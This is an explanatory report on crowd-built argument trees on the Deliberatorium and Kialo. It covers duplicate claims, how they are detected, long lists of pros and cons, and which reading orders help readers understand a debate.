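# Sprawl, duplication and shallow branches in crowd-built pro–con argument trees

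## How crowds build a pro–con argument tree

An argument tree is a written debate in which each point sits under the point it supports or attacks. The root is the thesis, the statement under debate. Every entry below it is a claim that makes one self-contained point, as a pro or con to the entry directly above. Claims can have pros and cons of their own, so the tree can deepen for as long as people have something to add. Since the mid-2000s, several websites have let large groups of strangers build a tree together. Much of the research has focused on two of them, the Deliberatorium and Kialo. Mark Klein began the Deliberatorium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2007 under the name Collaboratorium, and a company called Kialo opened the site of the same name to the public in August 2017.

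Suppose the residents of a city are arguing about traffic. After four contributions their tree might look like this:

- Thesis: The city should ban private cars from its centre.
  - Pro: The air would be cleaner.
  - Con: Shops would lose customers.
    - Con: Most customers come on foot or by bus.

A claim's level is the number of steps from the thesis down to it, so the points about air and shops are at level 1 and the reply about customers on foot is at level 2. The tree's depth is the number of steps on the longest path down from the thesis, which here is two. Breadth is the number of claims attached directly to the same parent, so it is two for the thesis and one for the claim about shops. A claim that nobody has answered or supported is a leaf. This tree has two leaves, the claims about clean air and customers on foot.

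The reply about customers supports the thesis two steps up, that there should be a ban, but it is labelled a con because it weakens the claim directly above it, the worry about shops. The label describes only that one step. Kialo Edu, the classroom version of Kialo, makes this a rule: each claim must support or weaken the claim directly above it.

### One post on the Deliberatorium

Klein's starting point, argued in *The MIT Collaboratorium* (Klein, 2007), was that people on forums and wikis repeatedly post small variants of the same idea because it is hard to check whether somebody has already posted it. Klein added that others keep a good idea to themselves because they assume somebody has already posted it. Klein later gave two examples on the Management Innovation eXchange, a website about management ideas. Intel ran a forum on organisational health that drew 1,000 posts from 300 people.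 A team then spent more than 160 person-hours summarising the posts and found a lot of repetition and little real debate. Google asked the public which charitable projects it should fund, received 150,000 ideas, and had to recruit 3,000 employees to filter and merge them, which put the project nine months behind schedule.

Klein's remedy was to make contributors do the sorting as they write. He adopted IBIS (issue-based information system), a format that groups had already used in hundreds of collective decisions. It has four kinds of entry. An issue is a question that needs an answer, an idea is one possible answer, and pros and cons argue for or against an idea or another argument. Recent versions of the Deliberatorium call issues "questions" and ideas "answers". They also add criteria, which describe what a good answer must achieve, and ratings. The result is a deliberation map, an argument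 tree that also holds questions and answers.

In a deliberation map, the root would be a question, such as "How should the city cut traffic in its centre?", rather than the car ban. "Ban private cars" and "Charge drivers to enter" would be two of the answers, each with its own pros and cons. People could then compare the ban with its alternatives instead of only arguing for or against it. A small map can also describe a very large number of possible plans. Klein worked through a case with ten independent questions and ten answers to each, where a plan can adopt any combination of the answers. Each question allows 2^10 combinations, so the ten together allow (2^10)^10 = 2^100 plans, which is more than 10^30. The map would need only 110 entries for the questions and answers, not counting the pros and cons.

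Now follow one contribution. A shopkeeper wants to write: "A ban would ruin my trade. Why not charge drivers instead? At least that would pay for buses." On a forum that is one post. On the Deliberatorium the shopkeeper has to "unbundle" it, in Klein's word, into separate entries:

- "Shops would lose customers", a con under "Ban private cars"
- "Charge drivers to enter", an answer under the question about traffic
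- "The charge would pay for buses", a pro under that answer

Before adding any of the three entries, the shopkeeper should check whether the map already contains the same point, because the rules forbid duplicates. If the con about shops is already there, the shopkeeper can rate it or improve its wording, and only the other two entries are new.

Only moderators can see a new entry at first. A moderator checks that it makes a single point, has the right type and is in the right place in the tree. If it passes, the moderator releases it for everyone to read, edit, rate and comment on. If not, the moderator leaves a comment explaining what the author needs to fix. Moderators don't judge whether the point is good. Under what Klein calls the "live and let live" rule, users who disagree with an entry may not weaken it by editing it and must add a counter-argument instead.

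In 2007, Klein listed this gate as one option among several. The alternatives included letting users repair a badly built map afterwards, having editors turn the best remarks from informal discussion pages into entries, and asking a few experts to build a skeleton for the crowd to fill in.

### One claim on Kialo

Kialo uses pros and cons without Klein's questions. Chaudoin, Shapiro and Tingley (2017) described it in *Revolutionizing Teaching and Research with a Structured Debate Platform*, in the month it launched. A discussion begins with one thesis, participants attach arguments for and against it, and others attach arguments to those, with no limit on the number of levels. A discussion can also start from several rival theses, which does some of what Klein's questions do. Jeuris (2018) wrote in *Socratrees* that Kialo was probably the most popular argument tool at the time. Its format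 is easier for newcomers, who only have to decide where a claim belongs and whether it is a pro or a con.

Anyone with an account can contribute to Kialo's public site. Kialo's team, posting as kialo on the web forum LessWrong, explained that people can only suggest claims until a discussion's creators invite them in, and that this also keeps trolls out. The classroom version's help pages describe the same arrangement in detail.

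Suppose a cyclist wants to add "Most customers come on foot or by bus". The cyclist opens the claim about shops and chooses con. As the cyclist types, Kialo displays the existing claims with the most similar wording, in case one of them already makes the point, according to Kialo Edu's *Avoiding Duplicate Claims*. If the cyclist has the lowest writing role, "Suggester", the new claim is only a suggestion. Only the cyclist, the discussion's owner and its admins can see it, according to Kialo Edu's *Suggesting Claims*. While waiting, the cyclist can build a branch of further suggestions beneath it.

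According to Kialo Edu's *Responding to Suggestions* (2022), an admin can then accept the claim, which makes it visible to everyone, or request changes and hide the suggestion until its author responds. The admin can also move the suggestion, which also moves any suggestions by the same author below it. Admins must accept claims from the top down, so a good reply has to wait until they have accepted the claim above it.

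According to Kialo Edu's *Participant Roles and Permissions*, only participants ranked admin or higher can accept suggestions. Editors cannot, but they can create, change, move and delete any claim in the discussion, and mark claims for review.

After an admin accepts a suggestion, Kialo prompts the admin to invite its author as a "Writer", and writers post claims directly. Kialo's admins therefore review claims from people who are not yet writers, while an error in a writer's claim stays public until somebody notices it. The Deliberatorium's moderators, by contrast, review every new entry, whoever wrote it. Here, "moderator" covers both roles and means a person or program that checks the form and place of new claims and can return, move or merge them.

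### What the designers hoped for

The most common aim is for each point to appear only once. In Klein's design, this was meant partly to save readers' time and partly to make the debate fairer, since a determined person can dominate a forum by repeating a point but can't add it again to a map that already contains it. Kialo also lets users show one claim in two places as a linked claim, without rewriting it. For example, "Shops would lose customers" is an objection to both a car ban and a charge for driving in. Jeuris reported that users hardly ever linked claims this way.

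The designers also wanted to keep everything on a question together, so that a reader who cares about shops could find the worry and the answers to it in one branch instead of piecing them together from forty pages of thread. People who disagree would at least see each other's arguments there, though Klein cautioned that nobody can make them read those arguments.

They also wanted gaps to be visible. In the small tree above, it is easy to see that no one has tested the claim about clean air. A question without answers, or an answer without arguments, is just as easy to spot in a deliberation map. Kialo also offers a "sunburst" view for large discussions, in which claims radiate outwards from the thesis. Kialo Edu's *Features to make your job easier* recommends the tree and sunburst views partly because they make it easier to see how developed each part of a discussion is.

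It is unclear how much of this came true, despite the enthusiasm of the early papers. The most careful experiment among Klein's own papers, reported in *The Medium is the Message*, examined the tone of the discussion. Klein randomly assigned more than 800 people to discuss eight newspaper articles on either a forum or the Deliberatorium, both without moderators. Software that scores rudeness from 0 to 1 gave the forum posts an average of 0.19 and the Deliberatorium posts 0.14, and very rude posts were about twice as common on the forum. Klein plausibly explains this by the first aim, since nobody needs to shout to be noticed if every point has its own place. But the trial did not count duplicates or gaps, so it gives no direct evidence on whether the map did what its designers built it to do.

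Klein himself raised the main doubt in 2007, which was whether thousands of volunteers would map arguments themselves. Around ten people had worked on each task with earlier argument tools, and a trained facilitator often did the mapping. He thought the incentives would be better in a large crowd, but he called it an open question.

As a crowd grows, the effort per writer stays modest, but checking whether a point is new takes more work. In the Deliberatorium's first large evaluation, at the University of Naples, 220 master's students discussed biofuels for three weeks and wrote nearly 2,000 posts, or about nine each. A 15-person doctoral seminar that used Kialo in 2016, before its public launch, produced 122 claims in a week, or about eight each. Contributors recruited through advertisements do less, and those in Klein's trial wrote about two posts each. To be sure that a point was new,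 a member of the seminar had to look through at most 121 other claims, while a student in Naples had nearly 2,000 posts to check. Search helps, but only if the earlier post used the same words.

Four problems recur in the records of platforms where crowds build these trees. People enter the same point more than once, for example as "shops would lose customers" in one branch and "retailers would suffer" in another. The list of pros and cons under a popular claim grows much longer than most readers will finish. Somebody has to check what people add, and return or move anything malformed or misplaced. Replies become scarce far below the thesis, so a branch can end at a claim only because nobody came along to answer it.

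Klein anticipated some of these problems. He warned that the volume of posts could hide duplicates, that two people might divide the same problem differently and build competing maps of it, and that users might "stack the deck" by posting one point many times.

### The two platforms in 2026

Kialo is widely used, especially in schools. Kialo Edu, which is free, reports 5 million arguments, 200,000 classroom discussions and 48 languages. If all of those arguments belong to those discussions, the average discussion has 25, few enough for a class to read in one lesson. Problems of size would then be rare in classrooms and occur mainly in the big public debates. Canadian Teacher Magazine, in *Kialo Edu* (2026), introduced the site to teachers in January, and in May Rutgers University was offering it inside its course software, according to Rutgers' *Kialo Edu* page. The public site is also still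 running, and by July 2023 it had more than 18,000 public debates.

The Deliberatorium's status is less clear. Klein's MIT page still links to the system and describes it as under development since 2007, with thousands of past users at institutions such as Intel, the US Bureau of Land Management and the Italian Democratic Party. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of software for public life, has marked it "Inactive" since at least June 2023 in its entry *The Deliberatorium* (2021). Klein's paper on rudeness is recent, but several of the newspaper articles in the trial date from March 2019, so the discussions may be years older than the paper. The Deliberatorium looks like a research system that its creator keeps available but few people now use day to day.

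Language models can now write pro–con argument trees faster than people can read them, so the record of crowd-built trees is the best available guide to what goes wrong when a shared tree becomes too large for people to read.

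## Duplicate claims: how they arise and how they are found

A duplicate claim makes the same point as another claim in the same tree, whatever the wording. People keep entering duplicates despite the rules against them, mostly for reasons that have little to do with carelessness.

### Why people enter the same point twice

Suppose the car-ban tree has grown to 2,000 claims, about the size of the Naples map, and a reader needs five seconds for each one. Reading the whole tree to check whether a new claim is a duplicate would take almost three hours, while writing the claim takes about a minute.

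Most Kialo debates are much smaller. *GraphNLI* (2022), a paper on predicting whether a claim supports or attacks the one above it, used a snapshot of 1,560 Kialo discussions from January 2020. The median discussion had 68 claims, which take less than six minutes to read at the same speed. The mean was 204 because some debates were far larger, and a careful author has much more to read in those.

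If an author skips the check and posts a duplicate, later readers and moderators have to deal with it rather than the author. An organiser of a similar project at Brazil's House of Representatives warned Klein, however, that having to read and search a map before posting might discourage people from taking part at all.

A well-sorted tree can reduce the search to a single branch only if each point has one obvious place. Suppose somebody has answered the worry about shops with "Drivers would take the bus instead". A new point, "The buses are already full", is a good reply to that claim, but it is also a direct objection to the ban, since people who leave their cars at home need another way into the centre. Two people could enter it in different places and both would be right. Klein noticed that people often attach new posts to something they have just written, edited, rated or viewed, so a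 point's place depends partly on what its author was last looking at.

Duplicates can be hard to find even within one branch, because they may be worded differently. "Shops would lose customers", "Retailers would suffer" and "A ban would kill the high street" make much the same point, but they share only the word "would", so a search for "shops" finds just the first. Kialo's *Types of Mark*, a help page on the labels users can put on faulty claims, describes another common case, in which a claim restates the one above it in different words. For example, "Fewer people would shop in the centre", entered as a pro under "Shops would lose customers", looks like support but gives no reason to believe it.

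Moderation can lead to more duplicates, because a newcomer's claim stays hidden while it waits for approval. If two newcomers suggest "Most customers come on foot or by bus" on the same evening, each can search the visible tree carefully and still miss the other's claim.

### How much repetition there is

Klein's main evidence of scale comes from two projects without a shared structure, the Intel forum and Google's call for ideas. Intel's team needed about ten minutes to summarise each post, which Klein thought was probably longer than many of the posts took to write. His account seems to rest on a personal communication from Catherine Spence, an IT architect at Intel, rather than a published analysis. Klein gives no count of the repeated points.

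Google gave its own account of the other case in *Announcing Project 10^100 idea themes* (2009). It confirmed that it had received more than 150,000 ideas, that more than 3,000 employees had reviewed them and that the review took much longer than expected. Klein wrote that the vast majority of the ideas were minor variants of simple suggestions, such as supporting public transport, but Google wrote only that many "shared overlapping elements". It pooled similar ideas into 16 themes, each of which could be implemented in different ways, so two quite different plans for better buses could end up in the same theme. The ideas also came in more than 25 languages, and reviewing so many would have been a lot of work even without duplicates.

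Neither case measures duplication inside an argument tree, but Kornish and Ulrich (2011) measured it among ideas. In *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, they counted repeats in five collections of 232 to 311 product and business ideas, which students had thought up without seeing each other's. Raters read lists of about 80 ideas and marked those that were identical or essentially identical. When two ideas counted as the same only if at least 70% of the raters who saw both agreed, 87% to 96% of ideas were unique, depending on the collection. When the threshold was 50%, 69% to 87% were unique.

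That is much less repetition than Klein describes, but these were small collections, and repetition grows with size. Kornish and Ulrich borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake from how often they catch the same fish again. If there are T possible ideas, all equally likely to occur to somebody, then n attempts produce about this many different ones:

u(n) = T × (1 − e^(−n/T))

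For classroom technology, the narrowest of the five topics, 311 attempts gave 271 different ideas, which puts T at about 1,100. With 2,000 attempts, the same formula gives about 920 different ideas, so more than half of the entries would be repeats. This is a rough extrapolation, and Kornish and Ulrich's 95% interval for T, 806 to 1,493, would give between about 740 and 1,100 different ideas. Still, it shows how duplicates could go from a minor nuisance to a serious problem when the contributors are a crowd instead of a class.

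People who share a tree can see what others have written, so they should repeat each other less than the formula predicts. How much less is unclear, because nobody seems to have published a count of the duplicates in a Kialo or Deliberatorium tree, even though removing repetition is a large part of the case for these platforms.

Researchers in a 2012 trial in Italy divided 640 people who had signed up to discuss electoral reform between ordinary forums and the Deliberatorium. According to Participedia's *Combined Application of Deliberatorium and Doparie in Italy* (2015), the forums produced 290 ideas and the Deliberatorium's maps 78, and the researchers needed 160 hours to recode the forum posts as a map. The Deliberatorium may have prevented repeats, or its users may have contributed fewer distinct ideas, but the totals are not enough to tell which. In their account of the trial, Klein,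 Spada and Paulson name measures of usability, activity and quality of collaboration, but no count of repeats.

### What duplicates do to replies, votes and counts

Suppose the tree contains both "Shops would lose customers" and "Retailers would suffer", and the cyclist answers the first with "Most customers come on foot or by bus". The second is still a leaf, so anyone who reads only that branch sees an unanswered objection, although the answer exists elsewhere in the tree. Somebody may then write the answer again, so that the tree contains a duplicate branch as well as a duplicate claim.

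Votes split in the same way. Kialo users rate the impact of a claim on a five-point scale. If 30 people rate one copy and 10 rate the other, neither score reflects all 40 opinions. Pooling the ratings later is not straightforward. *Exploring Discourse Structures for Argument Impact Classification* (2021) explains that Kialo's voters see all the claims above a claim and the ones beside it, and judge it in that context. Someone who rates "The buses are already full" as an objection to the ban is answering a different question from someone who rates it as a reply about shops.

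Duplicates do the most direct damage when somebody counts arguments to reach a decision. Suppose the car ban has three pros and five cons, and three of the cons are versions of the point about shops. The opponents appear to lead by five to three, but each side has only three different arguments. Something similar happened in the German city of Essen, where residents discussed budget cuts online and the organisers used measures such as the number of pro arguments for each proposal. Tanasijevic and Böhm report in *A New Approach to Large-Scale Deliberation* that people repeated arguments and went off topic, and that this affected the measures.

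Their own remedy was to limit the influence of people who repeated claims. On the forum they built, readers could rate the content of a comment as "agreement", "disagreement", "repetition" or "off-topic". A commenter's originality score was the share of ratings other than "repetition". The commenter's influence on the final decision was the lowest of eight scores, including originality. Somebody with five "repetition" ratings out of 20 would therefore have an influence of at most 0.75.

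In a four-week trial with students in Karlsruhe, 163 people wrote comments. Tanasijevic and Böhm give no repetition rate, and they could not confirm that the weights changed how people behaved. Another weakness is that the penalty falls equally on a spammer and on someone who searched honestly but missed the earlier copy, and it leaves both copies in place.

Repetition can be useful, though. Kornish and Ulrich found that ideas with many similar neighbours tended to get higher ratings than isolated ones. The city council would want to know if forty residents independently worried about shops. A tree without duplicates can show this only through votes, so it relies on people voting for their point when they find it already there.

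### Kialo's remedy, step by step

Kialo treats two claims as duplicates if they argue for the same point and serve the same "argumentative purpose", whatever their wording. "Shops would lose customers" and "Retailers would suffer" are duplicates as arguments about the ban because they serve the same purpose. "Shops would lose customers" and "Shops would lose deliveries" are not duplicates, even though they differ by only one word.

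The software can't apply that test, so it helps the writer do so. As the writer types, a list of similar claims appears. Clicking the right-hand side of an entry opens the claim in a new tab, where the writer can see what surrounds it. Clicking the left-hand side copies it to a clipboard. The writer can then move the claim to the current place, which removes it from its old one, or link it, which shows it in both. Kialo considers either option better than writing the claim again.

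Kialo Edu warns that the list is not exhaustive and asks people to look for duplicates themselves, especially in larger discussions. Anyone who wants to be certain therefore still has to do the three-hour search, which takes longest in those larger discussions. If a duplicate gets through, users can mark it, and moderators are then responsible for merging or removing it.

Permissions can also lead to duplicates. According to Kialo's *Moving/Linking a Claim*, a participant needs at least the Writer role to link or move claims. A newcomer with the Suggester role may find exactly the right existing claim but be unable to put it where it is needed, so the easiest option is to suggest a copy. This may partly explain why Jeuris found in 2018 that people hardly used Kialo's links, although he gave no figures.

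Jeuris's own website, Socratrees, encouraged reuse more strongly by requiring users to search for an existing statement before adding a new one. In a six-week trial, 45 of the site's 374 statements (12%) supported or opposed more than one other statement. But Jeuris had written 246 of the statements himself, so the figure is better evidence of what a committed user can do than of what a crowd would do.

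### What changes when a claim has two places

In a tree, every claim below the thesis has exactly one claim directly above it, so only one path leads to it from the thesis. A linked claim has two or more claims directly above it, which turns the tree into a graph, a network in which several paths can lead to the same point. "The buses are already full" would be at level 1 as an objection to the ban and at level 3 as a reply to "Drivers would take the bus instead". Anyone who counts arguments has to decide whether to count it once or twice.

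Graphs also allow circular arguments. Somebody could support A with B and, a few levels down, support B with A. A reader would notice this in a small tree, but in a large graph the two halves of the circle may be far apart.

The main advantage of linking is that work done in one place appears in the others, so the cyclist would need to answer the worry about shops only once. On Kialo, an edit to a linked claim, or to anything beneath it, shows up wherever the claim is linked. If somebody deletes the claim in one location, the other copies remain.

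Showing the same replies everywhere a claim appears is also the main difficulty with sharing a branch, because some replies fit only one of the places. If "Shops would lose customers" is shared between a proposal to ban cars from the city and a proposal to charge drivers, the reply "Most customers come on foot or by bus" makes sense under both. "The charge would be less than people already pay for parking" makes sense only under the charge, but it would also appear under the ban. Even the shared claim means something different in each place, because the reader has to infer from the claim above it whether the ban or the charge would drive customers away.

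One solution is to write two full claims, "A ban would cost shops customers" and "A charge would cost shops customers". Each can then have its own replies, but people have to duplicate or link every reply that fits both. Jeuris asked users to make every statement understandable out of context. His example was "Wind turbines are more effective", which means different things in debates about solar panels and nuclear energy. Many new users found writing this way unintuitive. It also makes statements longer as a discussion becomes more specific, so he suggested putting the context in tags instead.

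Socratrees instead let people argue about the link itself. When a user put statement A under statement B, the site created a third statement, "A supports B", which could have its own pros and cons. Users could attach a reply that applied in only one place to this new statement rather than to the shared one. This seems like the right solution in principle, but Jeuris reported that users found it confusing and made many mistakes, since they had to keep track of three statements and two relations at once.

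Linking therefore works best for factual claims that mean the same thing wherever they appear, such as a count of bus passengers. When claims predict what a policy would do, it may be correct to keep two similar ones.

### Where text similarity goes wrong

The simplest way to compare two claims is to count the words they share. "Shops would lose customers" and "Retailers would suffer" share one of their six distinct words, an overlap of 17%. "Shops would lose customers" and "Shops would not lose customers" share four of their five, an overlap of 80%. A program that relied on this score would miss the first pair, which is a duplicate, and flag the second as a duplicate even though its claims contradict each other.

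Text embeddings do better with synonyms. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. A program then compares two texts by the angle between their lists. "Shops" and "retailers" occur in similar sentences, so the model gives them similar numbers. But "lose" and "gain" also occur in similar sentences, so the claims that shops would lose customers and that they would gain customers can end up closer together than two paraphrases of the same claim. Klein writes that embeddings can mostly automate the detection of repeated points, but he reports no test of this. Debates are a hard case for embeddings because the two sides often contradict each other in the same words.

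A match between a claim and its negation is still useful. Suppose one resident enters "Shops would lose customers" as a con and another enters "Shops would not lose customers" as a pro. Evidence for one is evidence against the other, so the tree now has the same dispute in two places, each of which may have only part of the evidence. Socratrees stored a statement and its negation as a single entry that could be displayed in either form, and switching forms swapped the supporting and opposing statements. Merging the two claims on Kialo without also swapping the pro and con labels would put every reply to one of them on the wrong side.

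### Two thousand claims make two million pairs

To find every duplicate in a finished tree, a moderator has to compare each claim with every other. A tree of n claims has n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs, so 2,000 claims make 1,999,000 pairs. Kornish and Ulrich had the same problem with far fewer items. One of their five collections had 290 ideas, which made 41,905 pairs. They calculated that three raters, at 15 seconds a pair, would need 2,500 hours for all five collections, so they asked people to pick out groups from a list instead. At the same speed, a single moderator would need more than 8,300 hours for the car-ban tree.

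Software can compare the pairs in seconds, but even a low error rate can produce many false matches. Suppose 400 of 1,999,000 pairs are true duplicates, and a detector finds 95% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other pairs. It returns 380 true duplicates and about 2,000 false matches, so about five out of every six matches are wrong.

The number of false matches grows roughly with the square of the tree's size:

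| Claims in the tree | Pairs | False matches at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 68 (median Kialo debate in 2020) | 2,278 | about 2 |
| 204 (mean Kialo debate in 2020) | 20,706 | about 21 |
| 2,000 | 1,999,000 | about 2,000 |
| 20,000 | 199,990,000 | about 200,000 |

Such a detector could still be very useful. At 15 seconds each, a moderator could check the 2,380 or so matches in about ten hours, which is reasonable for cleaning up a tree of that size. Merging every match without checking would badly damage the tree. The work is lighter still if each author checks matches while writing, as on Kialo. Even the last person to add a claim to the tree of 2,000 would see only about two false suggestions, and that person knows best what the new claim is meant to say.

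The number of duplicate pairs doesn't show how many claims are surplus. Four hundred pairs could come from 400 points that people entered twice each, which leaves 400 surplus claims. About as many pairs could come from one point that people entered 29 times, since 29 claims make 406 pairs, but then only 28 claims are surplus.

Merging claims is also risky because similarity doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. "Shops would lose customers" is close to "Shops and restaurants would lose their evening trade", which is close to "The centre would be empty at night", which is close to "People would feel less safe after dark". A moderator who merged them pair by pair would end up with a single claim about both retail and crime. Kornish and Ulrich had this problem when chains of supposedly identical ideas linked a backpack with an umbrella to a hands-free sleeve for coffee cups. They solved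 it by treating a group as one idea only if every member matched every other member. The same rule would suit an argument tree, though it would leave some near-duplicates separate.

### Letting software place the claim

If authors don't search well, a program could find where a new claim belongs. Klein tried this on the Deliberatorium long before current language models existed, but he switched the tool off because he found its suggestions insufficiently accurate or complete. He planned to improve it by using the map's structure and favouring the parts an author had recently visited.

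To place a point, the program has to judge whether it is new, which existing claim it bears on, and whether it supports or attacks that claim. The last of these is the easiest to isolate, because Kialo's users have labelled hundreds of thousands of claims as pros or cons, and *GraphNLI* is one of the systems trained on these labels. *Assisted Debate Builder with Large Language Models* (2024) presents ADBL2, a tool that helps writers with this decision. The user loads a tree in Kialo's format, chooses a claim and drafts a reply, and ADBL2 shows how probable it is that the reply supports or attacks the claim. The user can then reword the reply until it has the intended effect. This would catch a pro that reads like a con, but the user still has to find the right branch.

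TreeDebater, a debating system described in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025), also makes the other decisions. After each speech, it updates a tree of the debate without anyone having to search or drag anything. It adds an entry for each new claim, places each attack under the claim it targets, and marks that claim as attacked. But a debate between two sides contains far fewer claims than a large public tree, and the system still has to detect duplicates to decide whether a claim is new. If it gets this wrong, it creates a second copy or buries a new point under an old one. A claim in the wrong branch also makes further duplicates more likely, because the next author looks in the right branch and doesn't find it.

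Current language models can read a few thousand short claims at once and handle paraphrase and negation much better than a word count does. The main obstacle for a machine is now deciding what should count as the same point, rather than searching, and people disagree about that. In Kornish and Ulrich's collection of classroom technologies, the 311 ideas counted as 271 different ones when 70% of raters had to agree that two were identical, and as 216 when only half had to agree. If a program uses a strict threshold for merging claims, readers see more repeats, while a loose one erases distinctions that some contributors meant to make.

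## Breadth without limit: long lists of arguments and what readers see of them

A tree without duplicates can still be too long to read, because people can nearly always think of another point. The easiest place to add one is directly under the thesis. A resident who wants to add "Ambulances would get through faster" as a pro for the car ban needs to read the existing pros only to check for a duplicate. Somebody who wants to answer "Most customers come on foot or by bus" has to follow the argument down two levels first.

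The list also has no defined end. Under Kialo's rules, claims should be clear, relevant and new, and the thirtieth pro can meet that standard as well as the third. For example, a car ban affects ambulances, florists, wheelchair users and house prices, and each is a fair subject for another claim. Writing a claim takes about a minute, but if a thousand people each spend five seconds reading it, they spend about 83 minutes in total.

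### How large the trees get

Boschi, Young and colleagues (2019) reported in *Who has the last word?* that Kialo debates had a mean of 204 claims and a median of 68. They later updated the paper with a crawl of the site from 28 January 2020. They started from the tags on featured debates and added the tags that appeared alongside those, which gave them 1,120 tags leading to 1,560 discussions. Scrolling back through the site's own list turned up the same number, so they probably had almost every public discussion. Removing trees with fewer than 20 entries and discussions with blank or deleted parts left 1,511 trees, whose sizes had a standard deviation of 463 claims.

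The number of claims per debate has a standard deviation more than twice its mean, which is a sign of a very lopsided distribution. One standard deviation below the mean would be minus 259 claims, and no debate can have fewer than zero. Half of the debates have 68 claims or fewer, and together they hold at most a sixth of all the claims on the site.

Debates on Kialo have 204 claims on average, but a claim picked at random is in a debate of about 1,250 claims on average, because large debates contain more of the claims (the mean plus the variance divided by the mean, or 204 + 463²/204). At five seconds a claim, reading 204 claims takes 17 minutes and reading 1,250 takes about an hour and three-quarters. Much of the writing on Kialo is therefore in debates that few people will finish reading.

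A newer crawl shows the same skew. *Reassessing the Impact of Reading Behaviour in Online Debates* (Thieyre, Beynier and colleagues, 2024) reports 377,182 claims in 2,959 public debates, with a median of 56 claims per debate and a mean of about 127. The crawl left out old claims that Kialo stores but no longer displays, so the lower mean doesn't show that debates got shorter. The largest debate had 3,539 claims and would take almost five hours to read.

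### Where the next claim lands

A tree of 1,000 claims could be a long list or a set of deep branches. Thieyre and colleagues also counted the replies to each claim. Very long lists are rare. At least half of the claims had no replies and 99% had at most seven, but one had 152. The average thesis had about eight claims directly beneath it. Most lists probably stay short because people run out of time, interest or ideas, none of which would stop a language model.

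The average number of replies per claim doesn't measure breadth, because it is just under one in every tree. Every entry except the thesis replies to exactly one other, so a tree of n entries always has n − 1 replies. If one claim has 152 replies, more than 150 other entries must have none, which keeps the average below one.

Boschi and colleagues imitated Kialo's trees with a growth rule called preferential attachment, under which a new reply is more likely to join a claim that already has many. The chance that it joins a given claim is that claim's number of links divided by the total for all claims. Links include the one to the claim above and those to replies below. In the small tree about the car ban, the thesis has two links, the claim about shops has two (one up and one down), and the claims about clean air and customers on foot have one each, for a total of six. The next reply therefore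 joins the thesis with probability 2/6, the claim about shops with probability 2/6, and each of the others with probability 1/6. If it joins the thesis, the thesis then has three links out of eight, and its chance of getting the following reply rises to 3/8.

The simulation grew 1,000 trees of 100 entries each in this way and labelled the replies pro or con at random. The trees broadly resembled Kialo debates, with many leaves and a few claims that attracted most of the replies. When the trees were aligned by their deepest level, replies were most frequent around the middle in both sets, though they fell off more steeply towards the thesis on Kialo. The artificial trees were least like the real ones for hostile debates, those with fewer than 30% pros. Because every artificial tree was the same size, the simulation can't explain why some real debates grow to thousands of claims while most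 stop at a few dozen.

The rule can also be checked against the lengths of the lists. In a large tree that grows by this rule, the share of entries with at least m replies settles at 2/((m + 1)(m + 2)). By this formula, two-thirds of entries get no replies, which fits Kialo's share of between half and three-quarters. But the formula also gives 2.2% of entries eight or more replies, while on Kialo at most 1% have that many, so long lists are rarer there than they would be if popularity alone determined where replies go. One reason may be that moderators merge and move claims. Many of the trees are also too small for the formula to hold exactly.

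It is also unclear whether popularity itself attracts replies. A provocative claim could get forty replies from people who never noticed how many it already had. Gómez, Kappen and colleagues (2012), in *A likelihood-based framework for the analysis of discussion threads*, tested how well reply counts predict where the next comment goes. In their model, a comment's pull on new replies is the sum of three terms:

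pull = α × (number of links) + β (for the opening post only) + τ^age

A comment's age is the number of comments posted since it appeared. Because τ lies between 0 and 1, the last term shrinks as a comment gets older. They fitted the model to four websites, then removed one term at a time to see which mattered most.

On Slashdot, an American technology site, removing popularity weakened the model most. On Barrapunto, a Spanish site that ran the same software, novelty mattered most and popularity least. On Meneame, a Spanish news site, the special attraction of the opening post mattered most. On Wikipedia's discussion pages, popularity did not significantly improve the model. Slashdot and Barrapunto looked and worked almost identically, so the difference between them probably comes from their users or subjects. Boschi and colleagues ran no such test on Kialo, and preferential attachment is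 best seen as a convenient way to imitate its trees, not an explanation of them.

### What a reader learns from the first few claims

A reader with five minutes can read only part of a long list of arguments. In *Ranking comment sorting policies in online debates* (Argument & Computation, 2021), Young, Joglekar and colleagues simulated such readers to find out which comment order serves them best.

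Their measure depends on a formal rule for deciding which claims are justified. The rule uses only the attack and support links between claims, so "justified" does not mean true. A claim without replies is justified by default. A con attacks the claim above it and anything that claim supports, and a pro beneath the con attacks the same claims. A claim is justified if every claim that attacks it is unjustified.

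In the full tree about the car ban, nobody has answered "Most customers come on foot or by bus", so it is justified and defeats the worry about shops. That worry can no longer defeat the thesis. The justified claims are the thesis, the point about clean air and the point about customers. To score a partial reading, Young and colleagues applied the same rule to only the claims read so far. They then divided the number of claims justified in both the full tree and the partial reading by the number justified in at least one of them.

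| Claims read so far | Justified so far | Overlap with the full tree |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis | Thesis | 0.33 |
| … and clean air | Thesis, clean air | 0.67 |
| … and shops | Clean air, shops | 0.25 |
| … and customers on foot | Thesis, clean air, customers | 1.00 |

A reader who stops right after the worry about shops understands the debate less well than one who stopped a claim earlier, because the reply to that worry comes next.

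Young and colleagues ran this on 4,365 trees from Kialo debates up to March 2019. The average tree had 29 claims. Many trees were fragments of larger debates that split when the researchers deleted blank or wrongly dated entries. Kialo has no "like" button, so they averaged users' 0-to-4 votes on each claim's impact and scaled the result to between 0 and 1. They gave claims without votes the middle score and broke ties in favor of the earlier claim.

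| Reading order | Median overlap after five claims | Median overlap, averaged over the whole reading |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest first, jumping between branches | 0.150 | 0.393 |
| Earliest first, one branch at a time | 0.188 | 0.433 |
| Most liked first, one branch at a time | 0.200 | 0.448 |

A second way of weighting the votes gave almost the same results. Showing the most liked claims first scored higher than showing the earliest first, by a statistically significant but small margin. In a tree with 15 justified claims, even a reader whose first five claims are all justified scores only 0.33, and seeing four justified claims instead of three raises the score from 0.18 to 0.25. The 0.012 gain from sorting by likes is therefore equivalent to about a sixth of a justified claim. Finishing one branch before starting the next raised the score about three times as much as sorting by likes did.

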